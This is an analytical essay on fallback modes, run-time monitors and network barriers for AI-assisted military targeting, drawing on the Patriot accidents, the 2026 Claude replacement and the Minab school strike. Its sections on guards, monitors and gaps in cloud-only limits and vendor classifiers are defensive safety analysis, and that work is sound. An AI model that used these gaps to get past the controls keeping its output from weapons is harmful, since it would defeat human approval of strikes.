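People have made this argument about nuclear weapons for almost as long as long-range missiles have existed. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) collects documents on whether the United States should fire its missiles as soon as its sensors reported an attack. Radar would give about 15 minutes' warning. In one false alarm, President Carter would have had three to seven minutes to decide if other sensors had not shown in time that there was no attack. In 1960 the planning board of the National Security Council thought it essential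 to avoid launching missiles on a false warning, because nobody could recall them. The board preferred a system that would report actual nuclear explosions on American soil.

NATO's commander wanted a missile force that could survive an attack and also react within two to five minutes of a warning. Gerard Smith, who ran policy planning at the State Department, questioned that year why a force that could survive needed to react instantly. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, reportedly told a general that the country would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that required 10,000 missiles. In 1962 McNamara turned down a new warning satellite, partly because stronger missile silos had made early warning less important.

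Burr reports that many military planners found it wholly unacceptable to absorb a first strike before retaliating. Their objection has some merit, because a country that waits loses weapons and perhaps the leaders who would give the order. Survivable forces make a slow decision possible but don't guarantee one. By 1979 the American war plan included an option to launch on warning, although the country had long had submarines that an enemy would struggle to find. George W. Bush called in 2000 for taking as many weapons as possible off high alert, but the National Security Archive (2019) found that the quick-reaction posture had stayed in place.

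The argument is easier to apply to a launcher in a conventional war. Much of the value of hitting a launcher quickly comes from preventing the rockets it would otherwise fire. If that is the only reason to hurry, and automated defences stop four of every five rockets, the value of speed falls by four-fifths. For targets that stay ten minutes on average, a five-minute hold was worthwhile only if a wrong strike did at least 19 times as much harm as a correct one did good. The defences lower that threshold to about four times the original value of a correct strike. Shelters for the troops would have a similar effect.

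Fast defences also carry risks. An automated system can shoot down a friendly aircraft, and there is no time to recall the interceptor. A rival may see a strong defence as preparation for an attack, because it would weaken any retaliation. Defences also give commanders more time to decide only while interceptors remain. A battery with 40 interceptors that fires two at each incoming missile can engage 20 missiles, after which a commander who has relied on it must again decide within minutes.

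## Working without the AI: fallback modes

Holds and recalls protect against bad advice from a model. A force also needs a fallback mode for when the model gives no advice because a network has failed, an enemy has jammed it or the supplier has withdrawn the product. It needs one too for when staff have good reason to stop trusting the model.

### What a fallback mode has to specify

A fallback plan has to specify what triggers the switch, who or what makes it, what takes over, which actions stop, and how normal work resumes. The table gives invented answers for a targeting cell.

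| | The model goes silent | The model seems to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No reply for 60 seconds | A second sensor contradicts three of the last 20 labels |
| Who switches | Software | The senior officer on shift |
| What takes over | Analysts watch video of the most important areas and write proposals themselves | The same, with the model's labels hidden |
| What stops | The search for new targets elsewhere | Every strike that relies on the model's labels, including approved ones |
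| How normal work resumes | The model passes a short test on known images | Someone explains the errors, and the officer signs off |

A timer can detect when the model stops producing output but not when its labels are wrong, so something outside the model has to trigger the fallback for wrong labels. Hiding the labels protects analysts from automation bias.

Planners can easily neglect the last row. If a cell normally gets 40 proposals an hour and the model keeps working through a three-hour network failure, the cell may receive 120 proposals at once when the link returns, many of them based on old images. Discarding the backlog and starting again from current video would be safer.

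### When stopping is not safe

A fail-safe system stops in a harmless state when something breaks. A traditional railway signal, for example, drops to "stop" when its cable snaps, and the trains wait. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, so it has to be fail-operational, meaning that its backup keeps it flying, perhaps with fewer functions.

A targeting cell needs a way to stop when the model is unavailable and a way to keep working without it. It can postpone a strike on a bunker until the model is back, but stopping may kill people if a missile is incoming or troops are under fire. Someone must also keep watching the target of a cruise missile already in flight, in case the missile needs to be recalled. Wei and Shu accept that a system that always stops when its model is unavailable may be safer than one that carries on regardless, but they call it "strategically brittle" if nothing can replace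 the model. An enemy who learned that jamming one link stopped every strike would jam that link.

The danger in carrying on without the AI is that staff keep up the old pace by checking less. Suppose a cell handles 20 proposals an hour with the model, but without it each of the four analysts needs 30 minutes to check a proposal. Together they can check eight an hour properly. If the commander insists on 20, each proposal gets 12 minutes. In most cases the commander should keep the standard of evidence, accept fewer strikes and decide which eight proposals matter most.

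### Simplex and run-time assurance

Engineers have a well-developed model for switching from a complex system to a simple one. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed it in the 1990s under the name Simplex. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), he explained the idea with the example of a student writing a program to sort a list. The student knows a fast method, but can't prove that his version is correct. He also knows a slow method, and can prove that his version of that one is correct. He runs the fast program first and checks whether the result is in order. If it isn't, he runs the slow one. As long as the fast program can't lose or change any items, the final list is always right, and he usually gets it quickly.

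When a machine is moving, checking its actions afterwards is too late. The Simplex architecture therefore has a complex controller that normally runs the machine, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. The engineers work out every state from which the simple controller could recover, and the monitor switches to it before the machine leaves those states.

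A diving aircraft gives a rough illustration. If it is descending at *v* metres a second, takes *t* seconds to respond and can then accelerate upwards at *a*, the height it loses before levelling out is

*h* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

At 200 metres a second, with a half-second response and an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, the aircraft loses 600 metres of height, so the monitor has to act above that height, with a margin. If the simple controller could pull up only half as hard, it would need 1,100 metres. A weaker fallback therefore has to take over sooner. Likewise, analysts in a targeting cell who need an hour to get used to working by hand have to start earlier than analysts who did it last week.

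Run-time assurance is the broader name for designs of this kind. It is attractive for AI because the complex controller, which could be a neural network that nobody fully understands, doesn't have to be verified. Engineers only have to verify the monitor, the simple controller and the switch between the two controllers.

The best-known example in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fielding on F-16 fighters in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain and continually predicts the path of an emergency climb. When that path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. Here the pilot is the complex controller. In 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived until the system pulled it up.

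By the early 2020s the Air Force and Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credited the jet's automatic ground-collision avoidance system with saving about a dozen aircraft. At least some of those saves are hard to dispute, because the pilot was unconscious and couldn't have recovered alone. The designers made the system act later than an alert pilot would, because pilots who fly low on purpose would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. A fallback mode for a targeting cell would face the same problem if it triggered too often.

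### Why a target has no altitude

Collision avoidance works because instruments can measure an aircraft's height and speed without relying on the pilot's judgement, and its path can be predicted from physics. No instrument measures how close an AI's proposal is to being wrong. The label an AI gives a bus doesn't gradually become wrong, so a monitor can't switch to a fallback mode while there is still a safe margin before the error.

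A second difference is that checking whether a vehicle is a launcher takes about as much work as identifying it, so a monitor good enough to catch every wrong label could replace the model. In Sha's sorting example, a simple program can supervise a complicated one because checking that a list is in order takes much less work than sorting it.

The simple fallback controller is also harder to design for weapons than for aircraft. Climbing is the right response when an aircraft is approaching almost any hillside, but the nearest equivalent for a strike is to hold fire, which is the wrong response to an incoming missile.

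Some limits in targeting resemble altitude, such as the distance to a listed school, the boundary of a unit's area or the number of weapons it may fire in an hour. Software can measure all of these, so a monitor could switch the unit to manual work before it reached one. The monitor would not protect a school missing from its map, a weakness it shares with collision avoidance systems, which cannot detect a hill missing from theirs.

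To detect wrong labels, a monitor has to use indirect signs, such as disagreement between sensors or images unlike those in the model's training data. These signs also produce false alarms. If 5 per cent of labels are wrong, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones, then in every 100 labels it flags 4.5 wrong and 9.5 right, so about two-thirds of its alarms are false. A cell that switched to fallback at every alarm would spend much of its time there. A single alarm should therefore send one proposal to an analyst, and only a cluster of alarms should switch the whole cell to fallback.

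### A dangerous change of mode: the Patriot in 2003

Even a well-chosen trigger can lead to an accident if people misunderstand what the switch does. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot air defence system for the US Army for decades, describes a case in *Patriot Wars* (2017). On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that the system had classified as a missile, killing both crew members.

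Patriot units then kept their launchers on standby, so they could not fire. This was a kind of fallback mode, meant to prevent another such accident, but the software that controlled engagements could still be in automatic mode. On 2 April, a Patriot unit's screens showed an incoming missile that did not exist. In Hawley's account, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending to prepare for a possible engagement. Because the software was on automatic, the system then fired without any further order. The missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

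Two separate settings determined whether the battery would fire, and the restriction depended on only one of them. When the officer changed that setting, she allowed the battery to fire automatically, apparently without realising it. A safer design would have made "ready" return the battery to a mode in which a person had to fire, and required a separate command for automatic engagement. The screen could also have shown what the system would do next. Against a real missile, the extra command would take a few seconds that the crew may not have.

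Besides mode confusion, Hawley blames crews' uncritical trust in the system and training that relied too much on routine drills. He doubts that people can watch an automatic system through hours of boredom and then take over competently in the one minute when it matters. That doubt applies to any fallback that depends on a person stepping in suddenly.

A strike chain could have a similar accident when its AI comes back online. Suppose a network failure leaves 30 approved strikes waiting to go out, and staff reconnect the network to see whether the model is working. If the approvals are still valid, reconnecting releases all 30. Approvals that expire after a few minutes would prevent this. So would a rule that staff restore the analysis software first and the link to weapons only later, on a separate order.

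### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon had to replace Claude, the language model in its main targeting software, during a war. Hegseth ordered the break with Anthropic on 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that he barred military contractors from doing business with the company, effective immediately. The military itself had six months to phase Claude out. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying it was a priority that troops not be "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations".

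OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, Scientific American reported. Connecting them took much longer. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products then used in operations against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems.

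Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had admitted that the department was "single-threaded on one vendor", said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that about 90 per cent of the overall transition was complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He expected to finish by the end of the month. Together with Stanley's estimate, this suggests that Maven changed over between late April and July. The remaining tenth missed the six-month deadline in late August.

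On 11 October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact. He named the replacements as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). People who build AI applications on the platform choose which model to use.

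An open-weight model is useful as a fallback because a military can keep its own copy, which no supplier can withdraw. Anthropic's Claude is unlikely to be available as a fallback soon, since a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company on 25 September (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

The replacement is good evidence that the Pentagon can change models within months while fighting a war. Sankar's claim that it had no operational impact is much weaker evidence, because his company sells the platform and he gave no figures. Michael said that Maven users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster" than either, but preference and speed don't show how often the new models are wrong. A prompt or workflow that staff tested with Claude may also behave differently with Grok, so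 staff should test again whenever the model changes.

The changeover was also an easier test than a sudden failure, because the military could keep using Claude while engineers prepared its successors. A cut cable or a supplier's outage allows no such overlap, so a cell needs a fallback it can use in the first hour.

Having several models doesn't help if the platform beneath them fails. CSIS reports that in March the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, wrote that Maven would become a program of record, a formally approved program in the Pentagon's budget. Maven has also replaced the six to ten older systems that Croxton mentions, and if the military has switched those off, it can't return to them. The department now depends more on one platform, although it depends less on any one model. The models may also fail together because any of them would receive the same wrong label from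 the same computer-vision system.

### Can people still do the work by hand?

When the whole platform is down, staff have only maps, radios and whatever video they can still receive. The 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people with Maven to match a cell of more than 2,000, which those 20 can't do without it. Even if Maven made them only ten times as productive, rather than a hundred times, losing it would cut their output to a tenth of normal.

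Another estimate comes from Sankar's claim, reported by Stan, that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. If two weeks means ten eight-hour days, the old method took 4,000 hours of work, or four hours a strike, compared with about 14 seconds now. At four hours a strike, 20 people working by hand could plan 40 strikes a day, a little under an eighth of the average pace in the war with Iran. The comparison comes from a vendor, and some of the two weeks may have been spent waiting for data. It also covers only planning, not finding and identifying the targets.

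The estimate assumes that the 20 still know how to work by hand. Medicine provides some evidence on this. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

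The fall is large for such a short period, and lost skill may not explain all of it. The study compared two periods without assigning patients at random, so the patients or the workload could have changed. When the doctors used AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, still below the earlier rate without it. If the AI helped at all, this suggests something besides skill had changed. Targeting analysts also do a different job, though both jobs involve searching moving images for small things that are easy to miss.

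Casner and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots still controlled the aircraft and scanned the instruments fairly well. They had more trouble with tasks that required thinking, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. The sample was small, but if the pattern carries over, an analyst who had used Maven for a year would still be able to enter coordinates and might be worse at judging what a vehicle at that location is doing.

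Some staff will never have learned to do the work manually, because they joined after the software arrived. Habits are changing outside targeting too. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the two models joined Google's Gemini on 31 August on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for unclassified work. An official with access to the portal told Vincent that staff may not bring in work unless they have run it through AI at least once. That is a reasonable way to teach people a new tool, but a force that wants to keep a fallback also needs staff to do some work without AI.

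### Spare staff, drills and a slower tempo

Militaries have maintained old skills as a backup before. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars, years after dropping it, partly because an enemy might disable GPS. Those lessons take only a few hours in a classroom, however, and practicing how to plan hundreds of strikes by hand would take much more time and money.

If planning a strike by hand takes four hours, keeping up the Iran war's average of about 340 targets a day would take 170 planners on eight-hour shifts. If those planners had other jobs and practised by hand one day a month, the drills would take up the time of about eight full-time posts, which is modest for a large campaign. It would be harder to release all 170 from their other jobs on the day the AI failed. Those jobs might include guarding networks or handling supplies, and an attack that disabled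 the AI could make that work more urgent.

A force could spend less by accepting a slower tempo. With 20 practised planners and 40 strikes a day, a commander would have to give up most targets that appear during operations, but could still carry out strikes staff had planned before the failure. Regular printouts or offline copies of the target list would therefore be among the cheapest fallbacks, provided somebody checked how old each entry was before using it. The slower tempo would hurt most in the opening days of a war, when an enemy is most likely to attack networks and has the most launchers left.

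Drills also take time from normal work, and in wartime a commander is likely to cancel them. To limit the lost time, one cell at a time could work by hand while the others kept using their AI. If that cell labeled the same images as the model, staff could compare the two sets of labels afterwards and investigate every disagreement. The drill would then help the force estimate how often its analysts and the model each make mistakes.

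## Barriers between analysis networks and weapon networks

Firebreaks cut AI off from weapons by separating the networks where analysts and models work from the effector network, which controls the weapons. A force that can work without its AI for a few hours can also work with this separation in place. The other safeguards depend on firebreaks, because a validator or a signed approval is useless if a message can reach the weapon by a route that skips it.

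### How the barriers work

The strictest barrier is an air gap, where two networks share no cable or radio link and a person has to carry data between them. Malware can still cross an air gap on the drives people use to carry data. In 2008 malware spread through the Pentagon's classified networks after someone plugged an infected USB drive into a military laptop in the Middle East. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably also arrived on a USB drive.

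Typing the data in by hand keeps malware out but introduces mistakes. Suppose staff copy 340 targets a day, each with 15 digits of coordinates, and mistype one digit in 1,000. About five digits a day will be wrong unless someone reads them back.

A one-way link, or data diode, is usually an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. No hacker or software fault can send data backwards, because the hardware to do so isn't there. But the sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it has to send extra copies.

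Militaries mostly use diodes to protect secrets, letting reports flow from a less secret network into a more secret one but letting nothing out. This does not stop false reports from getting in. A designer worried about a faulty model would run the diode from the weapon network to the analysis network. The model could then receive data on which aircraft are available and how much fuel they have, but could not send them orders. Orders would have to reach the aircraft by another route.

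The route between the two networks could be a guard, a gateway computer on their only connection that inspects every message. A carefully designed guard reads the permitted values, discards the message and writes a new one from those values, so anything hidden in the original is lost. It is in effect a validator on its own hardware, which different staff can run. Short messages in a fixed format pass in a fraction of a second, while free text and images may have to wait for a human reviewer.

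Barriers between analysis networks and weapon networks mainly stop a model, an intruder or a stray message from reaching a weapon by an unintended route. They do little about bad advice that arrives by the intended route. For example, a guard between the networks would still pass an approved order to bomb a bus, because the order is in the right format and has a valid signature.

### A training attack on live screens

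A military also needs a barrier between its test systems and its live ones. On 9 November 1979, test data caused screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon to show a large Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on higher alert, and fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board.

The attack that appeared on NORAD's live displays was a training scenario. NORAD had no separate facility for testing software, so its staff tested on the live warning system's computers. Accounts differ on whether a technician loaded the wrong tape or the software passed the data on by itself.

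Officers dismissed the alarm within about six minutes, after checking with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing. This separate link to the sensors compensated for the missing barrier. NORAD then spent about $16 million on a test centre separate from the live system. This closed one route for false data, but a faulty chip soon became another source of it in June 1980.

Targeting software could have a similar problem. The 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in exercises, with practice targets such as an inflatable tank, and soldiers learn most from training on the software they will use in war. If exercises and operations share a platform, a practice target could end up on a live list because someone set a filter wrongly. No public report describes this happening. Labeling a target "exercise" prevents the error only if every program checks the label, so a safer design gives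 exercises their own accounts and a network with no route to real weapons. The military must then maintain a second system, and if the two copies become different, tests on one will miss faults in the other.

### Failures that spread between networks

Network theorists have studied how links between two systems spread failures. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) uses the example of the 2003 Italian blackout, when power stations depended on a communications network that itself needed power.

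In their model, every node in one network needs a partner in the other. The researchers remove some nodes at random. Any node that loses its connection to the main group fails too, and so does its partner. The partner's failure cuts off more nodes in the second network, whose own partners then fail, and so on until the damage stops spreading. If the links within each network are random, with an average of *k* per node, the share of nodes still working at the end, *P*, satisfies

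*P* = *p* × (1 − e^(−*kP*))²

where *p* is the share that survived the initial damage. The bracket is squared because a node must stay connected in both networks. For a single network, the same formula applies without the square.

With four links per node, a single network keeps a connected core until it has lost 75 per cent of its nodes, and the core shrinks gradually. A linked pair of such networks collapses suddenly after the first has lost only 39 per cent. About 31 per cent of nodes still work just before that point, and almost none work just after it.

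Analysis and effector networks can depend on each other in this way, because aircraft carry the cameras that supply the models, and the models' output is used to direct the aircraft. In the theory, the danger comes from needing the other network, not merely from being linked to it. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed in a second paper that year that the collapse becomes gradual if enough nodes can work without a partner. A practised fallback mode therefore gives much of the protection needed under the theory, even if the networks stay connected.

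The model leaves out repairs and backups, and it assigns partners at random, which an engineer would not do. It also counts a node as failed only when the node goes silent, so an AI system that labels a bus as a launcher would still count as working.

Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2012), in *Suppressing Cascades of Load in Interdependent Networks*, found that adding a few links between two separate networks made the largest cascades rarer, but adding many more made large cascades common again. In their model, a node that reaches its load limit sheds one unit to each neighbour, which may push the neighbours to their own limits. A few links helped because each network could pass some of its excess load to the other. With many links, cascades spread more easily between the networks, and each new link also raised the total load the system could hold and later shed. In one set of simulations,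 large cascades were rarest when about 7.5 per cent of nodes had a link to the other network.

That percentage depends on the model's assumptions, so it has no meaning for a military. The general pattern may apply to workloads. A targeting cell with 200 proposals waiting could pass 50 to another cell, and if every cell did so freely, one surge could overwhelm them all. The pattern doesn't apply to false information, because a cell that passes on a copy of a wrong label still has the label itself. Neither model covers a correction that fails to get through, which is what happened before the American strike on a school in Iran.

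### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran, was in a building that had once been part of the neighboring Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence went up between the school and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. The school had its own entrances by early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

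In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at a building and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, explains that the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody corrected the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

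The military had another chance to catch the mistake shortly before the war. Three people told CNN that senior officials had received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, 2026). The alerts were part of the software that staff used to develop targets (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Two of CNN's sources said commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists.

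The war began on the morning of 28 February, a school day. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* gives the sequence of events. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40. When the news reached Minab, the school's staff phoned parents and asked them to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. Children were still waiting when missiles hit the school and the base. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45, but a father who survived it told the Post that he had reached the school at about 11:20, before the first explosion.

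Airwars, a British monitoring group, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. It estimates that between 157 and 168 people died. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

Information also failed to spread after the strike. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that early damage assessments pointed to American responsibility within a week. By early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage, in which analysts go through all the relevant intelligence. Central Command had also let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from the people involved, although Cohen's sources thought it could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes. A US official answered that the failures went back years and required a fuller, independent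 investigation, which was meant to replace the third stage. That explains the choice of investigator, but not why other commanders couldn't see the lessons in the meantime.

### What is established, and what part the AI played

American responsibility for the strike is well supported. Eight munitions experts told the Post that a video appeared to show a Tomahawk hitting a building near the school, and Iran has no Tomahawks. The military's own preliminary inquiry and a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States carried out the strike. President Trump has disputed this, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late October. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg story, Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

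The outdated record and the stranded 2019 note are also well supported, since several news organisations reported them, citing officials familiar with the inquiry. The account of the bypassed warnings comes from three unnamed sources who spoke to one network. It isn't publicly known who decided to go ahead, whether that person saw a warning about this site, or how many other targets had the same warning. American doctrine includes an optional step in which staff recheck the intelligence behind each target, but it is unclear whether anyone did so. The building's label in the database is also uncertain. One of the Post's sources said it was listed as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot nearby.

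The AI's role in the strike is the most disputed point. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argued in March that people had made the mistake. In his account, the base would have been on a list that Central Command had built over decades, and human analysts had missed changes at the site or failed to enter them. He thought AI would have been less likely to make this error, because an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have found the school.

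Bloomberg's later investigation, based on people involved in the internal review, gives Maven a larger role. According to EconoTimes' summary in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Maven's recommendations for the first day included the site, and some staff trusted them too much. The software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. No civilian-harm specialist assessed the site. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter that also draws on Bloomberg, adds that Central Command's team of such specialists had shrunk from ten people to one, and that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

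The two accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest. People created the false record and left it uncorrected long before Maven was recommending targets in Iran. Maven then showed the record to commanders in a form that apparently led some of them to assume it had already been checked. Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Nothing published shows that Maven ordered the strike, or that Claude, which powered some of its tools, handled the Minab record.

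The building would probably have been on the list even without Maven. It is unknown whether a slower process would have caught the mistake. Nobody had caught it in the years before the war, when there was plenty of time, so extra hours would have helped only if somebody had used them to look at a new image.

The Minab strike is the strongest evidence that missing links between systems can lead to deaths. It probably would not have happened if the note had reached the database, since military experts told Albergotti that staff remove a target once they identify it as a school. But the missing link was between two analysis systems. The case is therefore a reason not to put barriers everywhere, but it is not a reason to remove a barrier between Maven and the missile's network, which would not have hidden the note from anyone.

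### Free passage for messages that stop a strike

In 1979, false data that suggested an attack got through because there was no barrier to stop it, while at Minab a missing link meant that true data that would have called off an attack never arrived. Both cases support letting messages that favor restraint pass freely and placing barriers in the way of messages that favor force. The table applies this rule to a few examples.

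| Message | How the system treats it |
|---|---|
| This site is a school | Goes straight to the approving officer and holds that strike |
| Cancel the strike on this site | Goes to the weapon by its own channel |
| This site is now a command post | Needs a second source, then becomes a proposal |
| Enemy missiles are on their way | Goes at once to defences and shelters, but needs confirmation before any attack |
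| Strike this site | Needs a signed approval and passes through a guard |

A barrier between the networks should let through warnings that a target may not be military. A force that wrongly cancels a strike on a building can usually carry it out the next day, but it can't undo a strike on a school. The law also supports letting warnings through. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) sets out the customary rule that attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. Attackers can't follow this rule if the barrier blocks the warning.

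An American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 shows the harm a slow cancellation can cause. The aircraft started firing at 2:08 a.m., according to the military's timeline. At 2:20, the hospital's operator, Doctors Without Borders, reached an American officer at Bagram air base. Headquarters did not realise the mistake until 2:37. The attack lasted about 29 minutes and killed 42 people. The hospital was on a no-strike list, but the crew had taken off without that information. A direct channel from the officer at Bagram to the aircraft might have stopped the firing a quarter of an hour earlier.

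A data diode can't block orders while letting cancellations through, because both travel in the same direction, towards the weapon. Cancellations need a separate channel that can carry only a signed "stop" message with a target number. Factories similarly give emergency stop buttons their own wiring. An intruder who took over the channel could stop strikes but not start any.

An enemy could want strikes stopped, though, and honest mistakes could also stop them. Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, ten of which are actually schools or clinics. A good warning system flags eight of the ten, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, or about 50. Checking 58 warnings at half an hour each takes 29 hours of work, which four people could do in a shift.

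Suppose the system flags every target with old imagery, which is 600 of the 1,000. Checking them would take 300 hours, or one shift for 38 people. A commander with 20 analysts and a war starting the next morning will be tempted to bypass all 600 warnings. Something like this may have happened before the strikes on Iran. Reed cites Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers University, who noted that the intelligence on many of the targets was more than ten years old.

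Letting warnings pass freely therefore works only if they are specific enough to act on. A warning that the newest image shows a football pitch deserves attention before one that the last review was in 2014. Targeting experts cited by The Decoder suggest automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing anything odd. Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that rereads the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it, according to Erfan. Such tools suit the rule well, because their false alarms waste time and their missed cases leave the force no worse off than before. That holds as long as staff don't take the absence of a warning to mean that someone has checked the target, a mistake some of Central Command's staff seem to have made with Maven.

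An enemy could also register a missile depot on a public map as a primary school. A warning should therefore hold one strike until a person has looked at the site, but never delete the target by itself. Officers should be able to override a warning, as long as the system records who did it and why. Such a record would have shown that someone had bypassed the warnings on Iran, which instead came out through unnamed sources.

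The rule fails for air defence, because a false "stop" message could keep a battery from firing at an approaching missile, killing everyone the battery protects. A force should accept "stop" messages only from its own air defence commanders, and might let the crew make the final decision.

### Is the cloud a barrier?

OpenAI presents the location of its models as a barrier between analysis networks and weapon networks. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), on its February deal for classified networks, lists three uses the company rules out, including directing autonomous weapons. The models run only in the cloud (in data centres), never on "edge" devices such as the computer inside a drone. OpenAI argues that this arrangement "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons, as this would require edge deployment".

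A model that runs only in the cloud is unsuitable for some weapons. An enemy can jam the link to a drone, so a weapon that must keep choosing targets under jamming needs its model on board. A cloud model is also too slow for a weapon that must react within a fraction of a second.

Many weapons have a working link and enough time to wait for a reply. For years, American crews in Nevada have flown armed drones over other continents by satellite, with a delay of a second or two. Crews near the runway usually handle take-off and landing because of the delay, but it hasn't prevented strikes. If a program in a data centre took the crew's place, it could send the drone its targets over the same link. A loitering munition that circles for half an hour could wait ten seconds for a language model's answer. A cruise missile needs no link to the model if the model has chosen its target coordinates before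 launch.

The Pentagon's directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do without a person, regardless of where its computer is. Safety depends on whether a message can get from the model to the weapon without a person approving it, and a rule that the model may run only in the cloud does not prevent this.

The contract's restriction is narrower than OpenAI's stated limit. It bars the Pentagon from letting the system run autonomous weapons on its own, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The directive doesn't require a person to approve every strike.

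OpenAI says the contract ties the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force at signing, even if they later change. That matters because the White House ordered a revision of the directive in June. In the language OpenAI has published, the directive's 2023 date appears in a sentence about testing, but the clause on human control has no date, so a lawyer could argue that it follows the policy as it changes.

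Besides relying on cloud deployment, OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers that look for forbidden uses, and has security-cleared engineers working with the government. It can also end the contract after a violation. These safeguards work better in a data centre, which OpenAI can monitor, than on a drone, which it can't. But a classifier can't tell from a request to pick the launcher out of six vehicles whether an analyst will read the answer or a program will forward it to a drone. OpenAI's staff would need to see what happens to the answer, and the company has not said whether they can.

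A clearer contract would regulate the connection between the model and weapons. It could bar the model's output from reaching a weapon's software except through a guard that requires a person's signature for each attack. The Pentagon could then run the model anywhere, and an inspector could check compliance by tracing cables and reading the guard's rules.

### Programmes that join sensors to weapons

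The Pentagon is spending heavily to connect the networks that a firebreak would separate. Its umbrella effort, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, aims to send data from almost any sensor to the unit that can best use it. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that a March memo from the deputy secretary of defense made AI-enabled decision-making central to the plan to link sensors and "shooters". Every regional command already uses Maven.

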